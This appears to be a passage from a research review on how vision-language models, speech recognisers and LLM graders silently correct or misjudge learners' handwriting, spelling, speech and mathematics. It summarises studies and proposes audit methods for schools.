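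Research on pictures of objects has produced a similar result. A VLM shown a blue banana may say that it is yellow. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied such cases in ten VLMs and found that the activations encoded the visible colour about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The strength of this encoding was only weakly correlated with success (0.20). The visible colour's lead over the expected one in the model's last layer predicted success much better (0.85). They conclude that the models usually detect the colour but fail to use it in their answers.

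### Following the digit through the layers

A VLM processes its input in a series of layers, each of which revises the activations. Normally the model converts only the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama applied the logit lens to four models, using the images from the same-digit test. They supplied the transcription up to the last digit and compared the probabilities of the written digit and the correct one, such as 4 and 9. The lens could not pick out the digit until 62 to 87% of the way through the layers, so it cannot show what the arithmetic does before then.

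In the last layer, the false equation lowered the logarithm of the odds for the written digit by 5.7 to 10.6. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds fell by a factor of roughly 300 to 40,000. When the models had to report only the digit, the drop was 0.8 to 3.2, or a factor of about 2 to 25. Even during transcription, the written digit usually remained more likely than the correct one, presumably because the models started out so confident of it. The correct digit overtook it in 5 to 15% of the false equations, compared with at most 0.7% of the true ones.

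These measurements were post hoc. An earlier test, which was less convincing, checked a prediction that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had preregistered: in most repairs, the written digit would be ahead at some late layer before the correct one overtook it. This happened in two of three models, but the pattern was about as common in images where a triangle replaced the operator and left no arithmetic to do, so it isn't evidence of an override.

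Unlike the logit lens, which only observes the model, an attention knockout interferes with it. A model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of its input and output as it writes each token, and a knockout blocks some of those connections. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama blocked the connections from the equals sign and everything after it to the digits of the numbers being combined. If the sum causes the repairs, this should reduce them.

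The share of false equations in which the correct digit overtook the written one fell from 15.0% to 3.7% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 12.0% to 1.3% in Gemma-4-12B. Blocking the same number of tokens in the instructions made almost no difference. The share also fell in all seven models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama could test this way.

The knockout was less decisive on the held-out equations. Repairs fell from 1.1–7.3% of readings to 0.2–2.7%, but the number expected by chance also fell. The ratio of observed to expected repairs clearly declined in only one of the seven models, and four still met the criterion. All the knockout results are post hoc. They are good evidence that the written sum contributes to the repairs, but they don't show how a model gets the sum from the image or whether the sum is the only cause.

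A model can repair an answer before it has written the numbers being combined. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama told the models to put the result before those numbers, seven of the ten still met the criterion. System designers therefore can't rely on this order to prevent repairs.

### Why context helps with correct work

People also use context when they read. They identify letters more easily in words than in isolation, and *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* compares how VLMs correct misspelt words to how people read words with scrambled letters. Using context is an advantage with most handwriting.

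Suppose that 90% of a class correctly write 37 × 9 = 333 and 1% write 533. On one page the first digit is smudged, and the marks are four times as likely if the student wrote a 5 as if they wrote a 3. Before looking at the smudge, a reader should think 333 is 90 times as likely as 533. The smudge reduces this to 90/4 = 22.5 times. The best guess is still a 3, and between these two answers it will be right about 96% of the time, but it will be wrong for every student who wrote 533.

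When a student's work is correct, the expected symbol is the one on the page, so context can only help the reader identify it. But the expected and written symbols differ where the student made a mistake, so a reader who relies on context can make fewer errors overall while hiding more of the errors that a teacher needs to see.

The benefit can be large. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcriptions of difficult solutions were acceptable, compared with 55% for the more literal Mathpix. In one very faint solution, Mathpix lost part of the name of the alternating series test, and the grader took off one point out of four. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the whole solution correctly. A school that chose the more literal tool to avoid silent correction could penalise students for poor handwriting.

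GPT-4.1-mini did worse when it had less context. It transcribed one student's messy "divergent" correctly in the working but as "Dirugnt" in the final-answer box, where the word had little text around it. Most of its 27 unacceptable transcriptions came from trouble with layout, especially nested fractions, rather than from correcting the student's work.

Yu and colleagues report that after they told the model not to correct anything, it still made unwanted corrections in fewer than 2% of their samples. That figure appears to include correct solutions, which had nothing to correct. If only 30% of the solutions contained a mistake, for example, an overall rate of 2% would mean that the model corrected nearly 7% of the solutions with mistakes. The 84% figure also doesn't separate correct from incorrect work, so it can't show how much of the advantage remains for students who made mistakes.

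Sensible guessing of this kind does not seem to explain all the repairs in DiploMat. In the example of the smudged digit, a good reader would go by the ink if it were clear. If the marks were 10,000 times as likely to come from a 5 as from a 3, the 5 would be the better reading by about 111 to 1. An ideal reader would therefore repair mainly ambiguous digits, but the models also repaired digits that they had read as written every time when the arithmetic was absent. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama concede that a model might be weighing the ink against the arithmetic in this way, but only while it writes the equation.

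### Descriptions of real pupils' work

Models have more trouble with wrong work than with correct work when they describe it, as well as when they transcribe it. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 VLMs from 2025 on 2,030 images of real pupils' responses to school mathematics problems. The images came from ASSISTments, an online learning platform, and teachers had described what each pupil wrote or drew. Most of the questions given to the models were about the content of the response, such as how many squares the pupil drew, and a smaller group were about whether the work was correct. All 11 models answered the content questions less accurately when the response contained an error.

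Some problems might be harder both for pupils to solve and for models to read. Lucy and colleagues therefore used a regression that compares responses to the same problem. The models still scored 5.9 to 10.1 percentage points higher on correct work.

Pupils who make mistakes might also submit messier images. To check this, the lead author redrew 336 responses with a digital pen, one correct and one incorrect for each problem in the sample. The four models tested generally did better on the clean versions, but they still scored 4.3 to 9.6 points lower on incorrect work than on correct work, compared with 5.5 to 10.0 points lower on the original images.

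Lucy and colleagues then examined the four models' wrong answers about incorrect work. In one case, a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but the model answered that there were 9, the number in a correct solution. Between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the wrong answers, like this one, matched what was true of most correct responses to the same problem.

Unlike DiploMat, the analysis doesn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance. It also covers only questions that teachers had asked about several pupils' responses to the same problem, at least two of which were correct. Some of those questions were misleading for the response in the image. One was about the number of dots in the pupil's array, but the pupil hadn't drawn an array, and the model gave a number anyway.

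The gap between models' scores on correct and incorrect work may have more than one cause. There are fewer ways to get a problem right than wrong, so a model can often guess what a correct response contains from the problem alone. Such guesses may account for part of the gap, which would mean the models read correct work less well than their scores suggest.

Lucy and colleagues suggest that training may lead models to treat learners' work as correct. Developers want models that solve mathematics problems and do well on benchmarks, so they train them mostly on correct mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but Lucy and colleagues present it as one possibility and did not compare models with different training data.

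DiploMat provides some indirect support. The specialised recognisers, which had no large-scale training on general text, made almost no repairs, and three VLMs repaired less after further training on a mix of true and false handwritten equations. But the recognisers differ from VLMs in many other ways, and the drop after further training doesn't show what caused the repairs.

### Larger models and reasoning models

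Larger models seem to follow the image more often, although researchers disagree about this. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions about images that contradict common expectations. They asked each question with and without the image, and counted how often a model kept its wrong answer after seeing the image. In their opening example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and most of the leading models report the correct result, 114, instead.

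Most of Ma and colleagues' figures suggest that this tendency weakens as models get larger, although they conclude that it does not. In all six families of open models, the largest version kept its wrong answer less often than the smallest. For InternVL3.5, the rate fell from 52% with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 30% with 38 billion. The largest version also did better than the smallest in every category of question. But every model had its highest rate in science and mathematics, where even GPT-5.5, which did best overall, kept 35% of its wrong answers.

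Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that performance improved with size. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 gave the visible colour rather than the expected one in 58% of cases, and the 26-billion version did so in 87%. In DiploMat's held-out test, the larger of the two Gemma models repaired about half as often as the smaller one. But InternVL3.5-38B, the largest open model in that test, had one of the highest repair rates, so size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families.

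Large models still make silent corrections. Guo and colleagues show examples from models with 72 and 78 billion parameters. *ReViCo* (2026), a benchmark for finding and correcting errors in images of text, found that two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models achieved high precision by treating images as error-free. In a smaller comparison, one of these models fully corrected 26 of 100 images with errors, while people corrected 82.

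There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps, and it is not encouraging. When Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to work step by step, it kept its wrong answer in 48% of cases, compared with 43% without that prompt. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama turned on Qwen3.8-27B's thinking mode, which makes it reason before answering, and it still repaired errors at about the same rate relative to chance. In the same-digit test, the effect of the arithmetic rose from 6.7 to 13.0 points, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This was a post hoc test of a single model.

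Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna produced an average of 2,847 tokens per image and GPT-6.1 Sol produced 108, yet Luna repaired false equations about three times as often. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to reasoning, but Luna's longer outputs did not prevent the repairs.

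## Transcribing learners' spelling, grammar and speech

A transcription that keeps a learner's meaning but tidies the wording can remove what the teacher wants to assess. A teacher can ignore a misspelt word in a mathematics explanation, but needs to see the learner's exact spelling in a spelling test. Teachers also assess form when they look at which sounds a young child can spell, mark grammar exercises in a second language, or judge a speaker's fluency from pauses and false starts.

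Suppose a pupil writes, "My sister go to scool becuase she is six." The sentence has one grammar error and two spelling errors. A VLM transcribes it as "My sister go to school because she is six." If the teacher marks spelling and grammar out of 5 each and deducts a point per error, the pupil should get 3 for spelling and 4 for grammar. A grader that sees only the transcript gives 5 for spelling and 4 for grammar. The pupil also gets no feedback on the two misspelled words.

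### Misspelt words on typed pages

Researchers at Amazon tested how often this happens with typed text. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* they took 1,706 documents, about half of them research papers and the rest from the code-sharing site GitHub, and altered some of the words with four or more letters. They did this in three ways:

- They shuffled the inner letters, so that "standard" became "sdanartd".
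- They swapped letters for similar-looking ones, which gave "stsnbard".
- They replaced every letter at random, which gave "xkpmewqi".

They then turned the pages into images and asked seven systems to convert the images to text without adding anything. They scored the results with word-level F1, which combines the share of output words that are right with the share of the page's words that the system found. The table shows how F1 changed between the unaltered and altered versions of the research papers. The last two columns show how often a system that failed to copy an altered word wrote the original word instead.

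| System | Type | F1, shuffled | F1, look-alike | F1, random | Original restored, shuffled | Original restored, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general VLM | −11.4 | −14.2 | −9.9 | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | general VLM | −6.5 | −12.4 | −1.9 | 69% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | document VLM | −8.7 | −8.5 | −4.7 | 45% | 38% |
| MinerU 2.5 | document VLM | −3.2 | −7.6 | −2.2 | 18% | 50% |
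| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | document VLM | −0.4 | −2.9 | +0.4 | 33% | 63% |
| GLM-OCR | document VLM | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | 25% | 66% |
| Tesseract | character by character | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0% | 15% |

F1 fell by up to 14 points for the general models but by less than 1 point for Tesseract, a traditional OCR program. The larger Qwen model lost fewer points than the smaller one, but when it misread an altered word, it was more likely to restore the original. With random letters, which offered no recognisable word to restore, every system wrote the original in fewer than 2% of its failures.

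Tesseract never restored a shuffled word in these papers, but it restored 15% of the look-alike words it misread, probably because it mistook the substituted letter for the similar-looking original. Some of the VLMs' restorations of look-alike words must have the same cause, so shuffled words are the better test of silent correction.

A larger follow-up under the same title tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, restored none of the shuffled English words it misread. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini restored 24% of those it misread, and olmOCR, a model built for documents, restored 59%. A school therefore can't assume that a specialised model will transcribe more faithfully than a general one.

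Short words, which make up most of young pupils' writing, seem to be most at risk of silent correction. When the researchers highlighted one shuffled word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it, the model gave the original spelling for 8 to 10% of words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the longer ones. Misspellings can also lead to errors in the words around them. After the researchers changed about 5% of the characters on a page, error rates on the unchanged words rose to as much as 7.3 times their usual level.

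None of these pages were handwritten, and children rarely misspell words by shuffling letters. *Who's the Best Detective?* (2023), a study of fourth-graders' written math answers, reports that children tend to run words together, split them up or spell them as they sound. The Amazon figures don't show whether a model would restore "sed" to "said" more or less often than it restores a shuffled word.

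### Young children's handwriting

No More Marking, an assessment organisation that works mostly with schools in England, has used AI to assess nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16. Its system transcribes the handwriting, then judges which of two pieces is better. The organisation reports in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that the AI sometimes improves the writing as it transcribes it, adding sense that the original lacks, and that this can lead to a wrong judgement.

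The extreme cases come from children who are still learning to form letters. No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions*, a help page for schools, says that the AI may turn a series of loops and dots into a complex sentence. A script that no teacher can read then wins its comparisons with other children's work. This is closer to inventing an answer than to correcting one, and it does more harm than correcting a spelling because it is also unfair to every child whose work loses the comparison.

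The organisation doesn't say how often this happens. It sells the system, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. It advises schools to look through the original scripts and the transcriptions before judging starts, and to consider excluding scripts that a person can't read.

People don't always agree on what a young child has written. Before it used AI, No More Marking saw teachers disagree about writing from Year 1 (ages 5 and 6). One teacher couldn't make out any meaning in a piece that another judged the better of two. An auditor should set such scripts aside, because there is no agreed transcription to compare with the model's.

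Spelling tests may not need transcription, because the teacher already knows which word the pupil was trying to write. *Offline Detection of Misspelled Handwritten Words* (2023) proposes a classifier that checks whether the handwriting in an image matches the correct spelling. It also explains that ordinary handwriting recognition is a poor fit because developers make it more accurate by restricting the output to a word list or adding a language model. A recogniser restricted to dictionary words can't output a misspelling such as "scool".

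### Hesitations and grammar in speech

Speaking tests depend on transcription too. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and other software uses the text to judge vocabulary, grammar and fluency. Many researchers use Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023) ran a small version of Whisper on recordings from Linguaskill, an English test for second-language speakers. On the general version of the test, the model kept only 5 of 2,661 hesitations such as "um", and 583 of 2,201 repetitions, false starts and fillers such as "you know".

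In one example, a candidate says "the most the most cheap" and Whisper writes "the most cheap", removing the repetition but leaving the grammar error. However, formatting can hide grammar errors. If the transcript contains "$20", a reader can't tell whether the candidate said "twenty dollars" or "twenty dollar", a common beginner's mistake.

Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide these losses. It is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Researchers often remove hesitations and standardise numbers in both texts before calculating it. The error rate on the general Linguaskill test was 10.3% with such cleaning, but 16.4% against a reference that kept the hesitations and spoken numbers.

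After Whisper was trained further on 17 hours of Linguaskill recordings with verbatim transcripts, the stricter error rate fell to 8.1%, and the model kept 2,213 of the hesitations. So Whisper had mostly been leaving out sounds that it could recognise. Ma, Qian and colleagues attribute this to its original training transcripts, many of which people had already tidied up, so the omissions are assumption-driven.

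In *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues tested Whisper on another collection of English learners' speech, where the standard versions had word error rates of 9.5 to 10.7%. One version's error rate fell to 5.5% after training on transcripts that included "um" and "uh", and to 6.2% after training on transcripts that left them out. But the official scoring removes hesitations, so these figures don't measure how many the model kept. Prompting Whisper to include hesitations without this training often makes it add words that nobody said, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

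The clearest evidence on grammar comes from Switzerland, where Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues recorded 85 hours of English from 327 pupils in grades 4 to 6 and had transcribers mark the pupils' errors (*Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, 2024). When one pupil said "It have a Lampe", Whisper Large wrote "it has a lamp", correcting the verb and replacing the German word.

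They measured such losses with a score called WEPR:

WEPR = (S + D) / N

N is the number of words marked as errors, S is how many of these the recogniser replaced with another word, and D is how many it left out. Although the name stands for "error preservation rate", a lower score is better. Whisper Large had the lowest word error rate of the eight models, 25%, but lost 47% of the marked errors. A smaller model that Michot and colleagues trained on the pupils' speech had a word error rate of 30% but lost 38%. As with BLEU, choosing by word error rate alone would favour the model that loses more of the marked errors.

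WEPR doesn't separate corrections from other losses. When pupils wrongly said "have", Whisper Large kept it 59% of the time, changed it to "has" 23% of the time and left it out 13% of the time. Only the change to "has" is clearly a correction. WEPR also misses a common kind of error. If a pupil says "I have dog" and the recogniser writes "I have a dog", the added article doesn't count because the reference has no word to mark.

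Current speech recognisers still make more errors with learners than with teachers. In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on online Spanish classes, using reference transcripts that kept the learners' mistakes. The best system, Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, had a word error rate of 22.9% for learners and 12.8% for teachers. Background noise and switching between languages contribute to such errors, so the gap does not measure silent correction.

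It is less clear how much this changes proficiency scores. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Automated Speaking Assessment Leveraging Multifaceted Relevance and Grammar Information*, found that a scoring system did better when it had detailed information about grammar errors. A transcript without those errors would remove that information and should make weak speakers look better than they are. This is an inference, because the experiments tested the value of the grammar information and not the effect of a corrected transcript. A recogniser that garbles a learner's correct words could instead make the learner look worse.

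### Dialect and non-standard English

A recogniser can also replace a speaker's dialect with the standard language. Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, compared recognisers' output for dialects spoken in Bavaria with a dialect reference and a Standard German reference. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German reference. Two other families of recognisers, which don't generate text with a language model, stayed closer to the dialect in their spelling.

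Where the two references differed only in pronunciation or word endings, Whisper's best version wrote the standard form for 75% of words. Where they differed in word order, it never wrote the standard form, and 82% of its words were acceptable alternatives. Many of the spelling changes are harmless because these dialects have no widely used spelling system. Changes to grammar matter more because they alter which words the speaker appears to have used.

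Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", which is a regular feature of the dialect and not a mistake. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) found that all five speech recognisers they tested had word error rates 10 to 14 percentage points higher for utterances without the verb. The recognisers may have supplied the missing verb or misheard the words around it, and the error rate alone doesn't show which. The recognisers were small or old, but a larger model or more training data did not consistently reduce the effect.

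Human transcribers can introduce the same changes. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared six transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English, four of them made by people. The human transcripts differed from each other by 10 to 20% in word error rate. Differences in dialect grammar were the second-largest category examined, after hesitations and similar details. The researchers suspect that transcribers at the company Rev standardised some of the grammar, as its style guide asks them to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Rev trains its speech recogniser on such transcripts, so the recogniser can learn to standardise grammar too.

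Bias in scoring is a separate problem, because a grader can penalise dialect even when the transcript is faithful. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues tested for this in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*. They copied 394 typed answers from pupils, changing only the dialect feature in each copy, such as "you is" to "you are". These small changes did not affect GPT-4o's scores, but the wording of the prompt did. Earlier research that they cite found bias against dialect when GPT-4 scored essays.

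An auditor can separate the two problems by having the same grader score three versions of each answer: a verbatim human transcript, a standardised copy and the system's own transcript. A difference in score between the first two indicates bias in scoring, while one between the first and third comes from transcription. The two problems may cancel out, since a recogniser that standardises a pupil's dialect can prevent a biased grader from marking the pupil down for it.

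### Building a test set

The test for spelling, grammar and speech resembles the one for planted errors in handwriting, but it can use learners' real mistakes if people first record them carefully:

1. Collect scripts or recordings from the ages, first languages and dialects that the system will serve.
2. Have people transcribe them verbatim from the original, without seeing a machine's draft. Tell them explicitly to keep errors, hesitations and dialect grammar.
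3. Tag every error with its type and the form the learner probably intended. For a missing word, tag the gap. Tag dialect features separately from errors.
4. Run the system and sort the tagged errors into three groups: those it kept, those it changed to the intended form, and those it lost in some other way.
5. For each type of error, divide the number kept by the total. This is the retention rate. Report the share changed to the intended form next to it.

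In the sentence about the sister, the system kept the only grammar error but neither of the two spelling errors. The overall retention rate of one in three doesn't show this difference, so a school that wants to mark spelling needs the rate for spelling errors alone, which is zero.

The auditor should also count how many correct words the system turned into errors. Otherwise a system could score well for preserving learners' mistakes while adding many of its own. For reading aloud, *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) counts an error as detected only if the system gets both its type and its position right, so an unrelated mistake doesn't count as a success.

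Verbatim transcription is slow. The German dialect recordings took 5 to 8 minutes of work per minute of audio, so ten hours of audio would take 50 to 80 hours. Small samples give only rough estimates. If a system keeps 24 of 30 errors of one type, the 95% interval for its retention rate runs from about 63% to 90%, and it is wider if many of the errors come from the same few pupils.

Some features of speech are too subtle for annotators to create a reliable reference transcript. Two annotators who listened for dropped final consonants in words such as "test" agreed on only 60% of the 2,714 cases that Mojarad and Tang compared. A retention rate for such a feature means little if people can't agree on what the learner said.

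Reading the system's transcripts cannot replace this work. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that many of the words a speech recogniser substituted made sense in context and sounded like the originals, and warned that human checkers may miss them.

### When tidying is acceptable

If a science teacher wants to know whether a pupil understands evaporation, correcting "evaporashun" does no harm and may help. The fourth-grade teachers in *Who's the Best Detective?* did not treat misspelt answers as incoherent, whereas the models handled children's spelling poorly. Correcting the spelling first could therefore bring the models' marks closer to the teachers'. Similarly, *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) found that software using transcripts to classify what dialect speakers wanted did relatively well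 when the transcripts were close to the standard language.

Tidying becomes a problem when it supplies knowledge that the test is meant to assess. If a pupil writes "meitosis", they could mean "mitosis" or "meiosis", which are different kinds of cell division. A system that chooses whichever word fits the question answers it for the pupil. A safer design keeps the verbatim transcript, makes a tidied copy in a separate step, and leaves a word unchanged if correcting it could affect the content mark. The answer can then get a science mark from the tidied copy and a spelling mark from the verbatim transcript.

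## Testing the grading step on its own

A faithful transcription doesn't guarantee a fair mark, because the grader can still give credit for something the learner didn't write. If a wrong answer gets full marks, an auditor needs to know which step is at fault. They can find out by having the grader mark the same answers twice:

1. A person produces a verified transcription of each page, errors included.
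2. The grader marks the verified transcription, using its normal prompt, rubric and reference solution.
3. The same grader marks the machine's transcription.
4. Experts mark the original pages.

Differences between the experts' marks and the marks from step 2 come from the grader. Differences between the marks from steps 2 and 3 come from the transcription, apart from random variation. If the grader deducts a point for 3 + 2 = 6 when given the verified transcription but not when given the machine's, the error was lost in transcription. If it deducts nothing either time, the grader missed an error that was in the verified transcription.

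The auditor should repeat each run to measure the random variation. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 171 transcriptions three times each, the score changed between runs for 23% of them.

### What the circuit homework showed

Sun and colleagues made this comparison with their circuit homework. The 1,334 solutions came from 29 students working on 62 textbook problems. Experts checked transcriptions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the page for 513 solutions, from 11 students, and corrected them. The other 821 have expert marks but no verified transcription. The experts may have missed a few plausible corrections in Gemini's drafts, as with the labels in OmniHandwritingOCR.

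Six models then transcribed the 513 pages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded every version. The rubric has separate deductions for errors in equations, method, units and calculation, and for incomplete work. Sun and colleagues report two measures of transcription quality:

- The sample error rate is the share of transcriptions with at least one error.
- The error impact rate is the share of individual transcription errors that led to a wrong grade.

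The test compares the grader's deductions with the experts' at three levels. Suppose an expert deducts 0.1 points for an equation and 0.2 for method, while the grader deducts 0.1 and 0.3. They have binary agreement, because both found a mistake, and type agreement, because both found the same kinds of mistake. They don't have point agreement, which requires the same deductions.

| Transcriber | Sample error rate | Errors per solution | Error impact rate | Binary agreement | Type agreement | Point agreement |
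|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (verified) | – | – | – | 89.47% | 78.36% | 74.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.62% | 0.61 | 7.60% | 87.91% | 78.17% | 74.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.52% | 1.23 | 14.72% | 85.58% | 73.68% | 69.40% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.72% | 1.38 | 16.67% | 80.90% | 68.62% | 65.11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.54% | 2.05 | 17.89% | 77.78% | 65.50% | 61.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.70% | 2.76 | 18.05% | 77.58% | 63.16% | 59.84% |
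| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.43% | 2.79 | 19.60% | 75.05% | 61.01% | 56.92% |
| None (graduate student marked the pages) | – | – | – | 83.63% | 82.46% | 81.29% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview made at least one error in 37.62% of its transcriptions, but only 7.60% of the errors changed a grade. It averaged 0.61 errors per solution, or about 313 in total, of which roughly 24 changed a grade. Compared with the verified transcriptions, agreement fell by eight solutions at the binary level and by one at each of the other two levels. GPT-5.1 graded each transcription only once, so a difference of one solution could easily be due to chance.

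The error impact rate covers misreadings of every kind, not just silent corrections. Sun and colleagues say these misreadings mostly led to undeserved deductions, so their later regrading step looks only at solutions that lost points. Misread symbols and digits changed a grade about 20% of the time, often more than twice the rate for misread diagrams. Silent corrections typically change a symbol or digit too, but Sun and colleagues don't count them separately.

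GPT-5.1 still made grading errors when it worked from verified transcriptions. It was better than the graduate student at noticing that a solution contained a mistake. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because the student overlooked minor irregularities when the main reasoning was correct. But GPT-5.1 did worse than the student on the types of error (78.36% against 82.46%) and on the deductions, where it trailed by almost seven percentage points.

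All these agreement figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. About 72% of the 513 solutions were correct. If the experts deducted nothing from those, a grader that gave everyone full marks would agree with the experts on about 72% of solutions at all three levels. GPT-5.1's point agreement was only two percentage points above this baseline with perfect transcriptions, and it was below the baseline with five of the six machine transcribers. GPT-5.1 was still far more useful than a grader that never finds a mistake, but agreement alone doesn't measure how many wrong answers it accepted.

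### How a grader supplies missing work

When answers are short, a keyword can be enough for a model to give credit, as in the University of Georgia example about heat and particles. That test used Mixtral, an older open model. A more detailed, human-written rubric raised its accuracy from 33.5% to just over 50% but did not solve the problem.

Human graders can also adopt the model's interpretation of an answer. In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023), educators made small changes to their marks after reading a language model's assessment, partly because the model's interpretation made some unclear answers easier to understand. The paper points out that educators should grade what the student wrote without assuming too much about what the student meant. Anyone checking AI marks should therefore read the student's answer before the model's comments.

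Some graders also give points for effort. Tan, Zhang and Mu (2024), in *Error Tolerance in Automatic Short Answer Grading with Large Language Models*, had the model ERNIE 4.0 grade Chinese tests from elementary schools, once from raw machine transcriptions and once after correcting the recognition errors. The model's accuracy differed substantially between the two versions. It also gave points to some incorrect answers, which Tan and colleagues interpret as credit for trying. A teacher may want to reward effort, but if the rubric doesn't, these points make the learner seem to know more than they do.

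In longer work, a grader may treat an outline as if the learner had completed it. *RefGrader* (2025) asked models to find every error in competition proofs and then score them from 0 to 7. Proofs that deserved 0 to 3 often got a few points too many, and the models tended to credit incomplete outlines. Good presentation can make gaps in a proof harder to notice. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Of the 20 proofs whose scores changed most when the grader had these materials, 80% were polished but had fundamental logical errors.

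A reference solution could make the problem worse, because it puts the missing step in the grader's prompt. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that their grader was too lenient towards wrong reasoning that followed the rubric's familiar steps. But they did not test whether the rubric caused the leniency, and the proof results suggest that reference material usually helps. A reference solution can also make a grader too harsh. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model sometimes gave students lower marks because their approach differed from the instructor's.

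To test whether a grader is filling gaps in learners' answers from the reference solution, an auditor can remove one necessary step from each of several answers and have the grader mark them with and without the reference. If it gives credit for the missing step more often when it has the reference, it is probably filling the gaps.

With program code, it is harder to tell whether a grader supplied the missing part or overlooked the gap. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases in which models accepted faulty code. In 37% of them, the model missed wrong behaviour, such as the absence of a check for empty values that the task had explicitly requested. In another 32%, the model lacked enough information about the surrounding code.

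An AI grader can give a higher mark than a teacher without having filled in the student's missing work. For one incomplete calculus solution at Irvine, the AI gave 5 points and the teaching assistant gave 2. The AI's rubric gave partial credit for each of four parts of the solution, whereas the teaching assistant had only a few possible scores. The AI's comments correctly listed what was missing.

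### Errors in both directions

Models often judge wrong work less accurately than correct work. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daheim and colleagues in which language models were worse at verifying students' mathematics when it contained errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found a similar pattern in feedback on statistics exams. About 11% of comments on incorrect answers were faulty, compared with 3% of comments on correct answers, and incorrect answers accounted for 137 of the 167 faulty comments. But these were errors in feedback rather than marks, and many were wrong explanations rather than undeserved praise.

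Graders of code often make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took one correct and one faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks and asked five models whether each program met the requirements. On a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain and fix any problems, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones, or 88% of them.

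When the models rejected correct programs, nearly half of the reasons they gave were alleged logic errors, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were requirements that the task didn't contain. A request for a fix may suggest to the model that something needs fixing. But when asked for a yes or no on a different set of programs, Mistral-Small-3.1 accepted 40% of the faulty ones. All five models are now old, and the programs came from benchmarks rather than students, so the main lesson is that a test needs both correct and faulty programs to detect both kinds of mistake. In Jin and Chen's results, false rejections far outnumbered false acceptances.

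Mathematics graders can also be too harsh. The model in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt* often correctly identified a mistake but treated it as more serious than the teaching assistants did. It also deducted points for skipping steps that the course's conventions allowed students to omit. But *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that models graded fully correct handwritten solutions fairly reliably and were slightly generous with partial credit.

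Results on the DrawEduMath questions about correctness show how much this varies between models. These questions make up 8.5% of the benchmark and were the hardest type for the VLMs that Lucy and colleagues tested. About half are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pupil put the decimal point in the right place. Some models scored close to 50% on these, about what guessing would achieve. Some tended to report errors in correct work and others to miss real ones, and even versions from the same developer differed. A school should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model behind its grader changes.

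Lucy and colleagues also tried to separate judging the work from reading the image. They gave the models a teacher's written description of the pupil's response along with the image, leaving out 262 images whose descriptions might reveal the answer. The descriptions improved the models' answers about correctness, but the models still did worse on these questions than on other kinds of question without descriptions, so misreading explains only part of the problem, as with the circuit homework.

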